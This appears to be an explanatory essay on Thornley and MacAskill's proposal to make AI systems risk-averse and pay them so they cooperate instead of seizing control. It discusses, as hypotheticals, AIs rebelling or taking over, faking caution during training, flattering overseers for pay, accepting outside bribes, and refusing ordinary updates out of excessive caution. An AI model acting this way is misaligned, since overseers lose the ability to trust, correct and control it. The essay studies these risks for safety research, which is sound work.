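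Suppose the agent can save the company up to $100,000. The company pays it nothing for no savings, $60 for savings of $50,000 and $230 for the full amount. At a = 0.01, the agent values a sure saving of $50,000 almost exactly as much as an even chance of $100,000 or nothing, because the payments rise faster than the savings and so offset its risk aversion. But the company has to measure the savings first. That requires an agreed unit, which software management lacks.

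The same calculation underlies a proposed training method, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning. Developers leave the reward r unchanged and pay the AI an amount P that raises its utility in proportion to the reward:

U(A + P) − U(A) = βr

A is what the AI already has, and β is a scaling factor. The full rule also allows for discounting. The rule calculates money from reward, the reverse of the running-total reward described earlier. If each reward is worth 0.1 of utility, the first pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69. No payment is large enough to provide a tenth, so developers have to cap the rewards or choose a smaller β.

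Any policy that raises the average reward now also raises the average utility of the AI's money, even in tasks where nobody knows the odds. But an AI that pursues only reward and ignores its payments scores just as well as one that values them with the intended caution. So the method discourages AIs from pursuing money with the wrong attitude to risk, but it gives them no reason to want money. It also has no effect on risk attitudes when a task has only two possible scores, because every agent then tries to get the better one.

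### Does cooperation count as the safe option?

In the basic example, cooperating is the safe option, as holding nothing is in a market. But an AI that fears disasters might consider cooperation risky and try to seize control to prevent them. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, where each dollar makes one blue paperclip or prevents one red one. It would give up a near-certain and arbitrarily large number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones.

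They then add a 20% risk of such a catastrophe, which only a successful rebellion would prevent. Rebelling would reduce the risk to 10%. The AI still cooperates, because being paid 394 blue paperclips makes a catastrophe about 51 times less bad by its own measure. The 20% risk from cooperating consists of a 9.8% chance of catastrophe without payment and a 10.2% chance of catastrophe with payment. The second counts for only about 0.2 percentage points, so the total is just under the 10% risk from rebelling.

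This works only if the payment still does some good after the catastrophe. The chance of getting paid and keeping the benefit through a catastrophe must exceed the chance of a successful rebellion. With a 51% chance of payment, the AI must be at least 98% sure that the benefit would last, but with a 99% chance, it need only be about 51% sure.

Thornley calls this "banking" a payment and expects almost all goals to allow it. An AI that wants to create paperclips can make them now, and one that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 can launch some into space. Only one part of the AI's goals needs to work this way. A software agent that cared only about keeping one company's systems running would have difficulty meeting this condition, since nothing it bought would outlast the company.

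Long-run uncertainty raises a similar objection. Even a small purchase of paperclips affects which people meet, which children are born and which companies they found, so the AI can't predict how many paperclips the world will eventually contain. Taking control would remove this uncertainty. Thornley and MacAskill model this by adding the same random quantity to every outcome except successful rebellion, which they value at 1,000 paperclips. The payment needed to prevent rebellion rises from the equivalent of 392.95 paperclips to at most 393.18, however large the uncertainty. A failed rebellion would leave the AI in the same uncertain world without pay, and an AI this cautious gives that risk more weight than the benefit of control. The calculation again assumes that payment keeps its value in the worst futures.

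### Refusing useful instructions

A cautious AI might also disobey instructions that carry a small risk of disaster. Suppose the software agent cares only about the customers' welfare, and the company tells it to move their data to a better provider. The agent expects the move to help almost everyone but to raise the chance of a disastrous loss from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If it is paid only for obeying, it will accept this tenfold increase only when it is at least 90% sure that it would still receive and use its payment if disaster struck. For a thousandfold increase, it would need to be 99.9% sure.

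Thornley and MacAskill concede that payments do not fully solve this problem. An AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximising welfare. They prefer AIs that follow instructions within rules, for which causing a catastrophe would be a serious act of disobedience.

This narrows the proposal to certain goals, and some of the difficulty may remain even for those. Most changes to a company's software carry a tiny chance of exposing private data. If the agent is as cautious about breaking a privacy rule as the paperclip AI is about red paperclips, it may refuse ordinary updates.

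### Advice that nobody can check yet

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, asked what happens when people want a cautious AI's advice on controlling a more powerful one. The AI can rebel, tell people what they want to hear, or give honest advice that they might reject. If they pay only for advice they accept, the AI risks losing the payment by being honest instead of flattering them. The more it cares about the payment, the stronger its incentive to flatter.

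Thornley replied that people should pay a base amount for any plan that isn't clearly sabotaged, and a bonus later if humanity survives and approves of the work. Honest advice then earns the base amount plus a chance of the bonus. But Thornley accepted that an AI with $500 already has 99.3% of its maximum utility. The bonus can add at most the remaining 0.7%, so the AI will not propose any plan that carries a 0.7% or higher risk of losing its base pay. Thornley suggested guaranteeing the base pay almost regardless of the plan, and perhaps lowering it.

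The base payment and the bonus compete for the same limited amount of utility:

| Guaranteed base pay | Base pay alone prevents rebellion up to this chance of success | Most that a bonus can add |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 63% | 37% |
| $200 | 86.5% | 13.5% |
| $500 | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Each percentage point of utility that the base pay provides can't be used to motivate good advice, so a developer would set the base pay high if they fear rebellion and low if they mainly need careful work. Thornley also agreed that even the right incentives only give an AI a reason to try, and it may not be able to find a good plan.

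### Rival offers and unreliable employers

If small payments can steer an AI, outsiders might bribe it. CARA gives some protection, because the AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. It would prefer a 51% chance of $394 from its developer to a 50% chance of the universe from a rival. The AI also has reason to distrust outsiders, since their offers might be tests. However, an outsider with a better reputation than the developer could outbid the developer for little money.

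In an exchange with Thornley, the computer scientist Wei Dai argued that the developer is a permanent danger to the AI because it could cut off the AI's money through a mistake or a change of policy. This risk accumulates over the years and might eventually exceed the one-time risk that someone detects an escape. Thornley answered that a CARA agent is effectively short-sighted about money, since at any moment it mainly wants about $400 more than it already has. At $10 a day, earning that takes 40 days, and a developer is unlikely to fail in so short a time, whereas an escape could fail at once. This reply also depends on banking, because the AI must be able to spend its earlier wages on something that the developer's failure wouldn't undo.

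### Reasoning out of caution, or faking it

Thornley and MacAskill say that preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe seems unwise, and a sophisticated AI might reason its way out of such an attitude. They reply that CARA lacks the usual defects that would give the AI a reason to abandon it. A CARA agent maximises expected utility, so nobody can lead it through a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it worse off. Repetition doesn't make it more willing to gamble either, as the earlier example of a hundred coin flips showed, and the same holds if a hundred copies face one gamble each.

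These arguments show that the attitude isn't self-defeating. An AI could still drop it for another reason, such as deciding that it should pursue its goals more ambitiously. Real AIs will also only approximate CARA, and their approximations may have some defects that exact CARA avoids.

A more serious possibility is that an AI fakes caution. An AI that wants vast resources and knows it is in training can choose the safe option on every test and rebel later. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their method fails if such an AI gets through training undetected. They argue that this is less likely with risk aversion than with a goal such as following instructions, because training can succeed with many different goals as long as the AI pursues them cautiously, and because the utility function is simple. An AI might also learn this function before it understands its situation well enough to fake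 anything. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to prefer safe gambles from a single pass through 32 examples.

That experiment shows that a model can quickly learn to make cautious choices, but not that the caution will carry over to other settings. The experiments with Qwen models showed that a model can learn to choose cautiously from a menu and still stake everything when it has no menu. Language models also learn a lot about AI training from their pretraining text, so developers may have less time to instil caution than the argument assumes.

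### When rebellion is almost sure to succeed

No payment will dissuade an AI from rebelling if it thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as getting paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept this limit for extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker ones, which could reveal their own misalignment, find security flaws and help to align their successors. Even a powerful AI may pass through a stage in training when it can't rule out that an apparent chance to rebel is a test.

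A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that risk-averse AIs would give no warning shots. They would not attempt the early, failed rebellions that might alert people to the danger, and would rebel only once nobody could stop them. MacAskill replied that an AI that revealed its misalignment in exchange for payment would have a similar effect without the damage. Thornley gave an example of a test for misalignment, in which anyone with access to the AI gives it $100 and tells it to donate the money to a particular charity. If the AI spends the money on something else, it has revealed that it has a different goal.

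A failed takeover attempt would probably alarm far more people than a misspent $100. But waiting for such an attempt means running AIs that believe they have a real chance of success, and some of them may be right. The case for cautious AIs is therefore strongest if people would act on less alarming evidence and use the extra time to make later systems safer.

### Whose attitude to risk?

In Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, the AI's caution about its own resources protects everyone else. How much risk it should take with other people's money, data or safety is a separate decision. In its 2024 work on risk alignment, Rethink Priorities considers users, developers and society, whose interests can conflict.

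The user is the natural choice when the user bears the consequences. A start-up with three months of money left may sensibly accept a risky update that a hospital would refuse, so a single setting would serve one of them badly. But the software agent's mistakes also affect the company's customers. Suppose a breach would cost the customers $5 million and the company is worth $1 million. If the owners can lose no more than the company, they will count a 1% chance of a breach as an expected loss of at most $10,000, although the expected harm to customers is $50,000. An agent that adopted the owners' attitude would take risks at the customers' expense.

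Liability for a reckless agent gives its developer a reason to be cautious, but it can also make the developer too cautious. The developer may be blamed when an update fails, but not when a customer's business slowly falls behind because its agent never changes anything. Setting one cautious default for everyone also overrides users who understand the risks and would bear them alone.

Some risks appear only when many companies use the same agent. Suppose 10,000 companies each accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that their agent causes a serious outage. If the outages are independent, about one company a year has one. If a single flaw in the agent causes every outage, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that all 10,000 companies fail together. Each company faces the same odds either way, so it has no reason to choose a different setting. But for the public, a shared flaw could mean that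 hospitals, banks and shops all stop working on the same day. No user's risk setting can account for this shared risk, so a developer or regulator has to limit it directly, for example by requiring that updates reach companies at different times.
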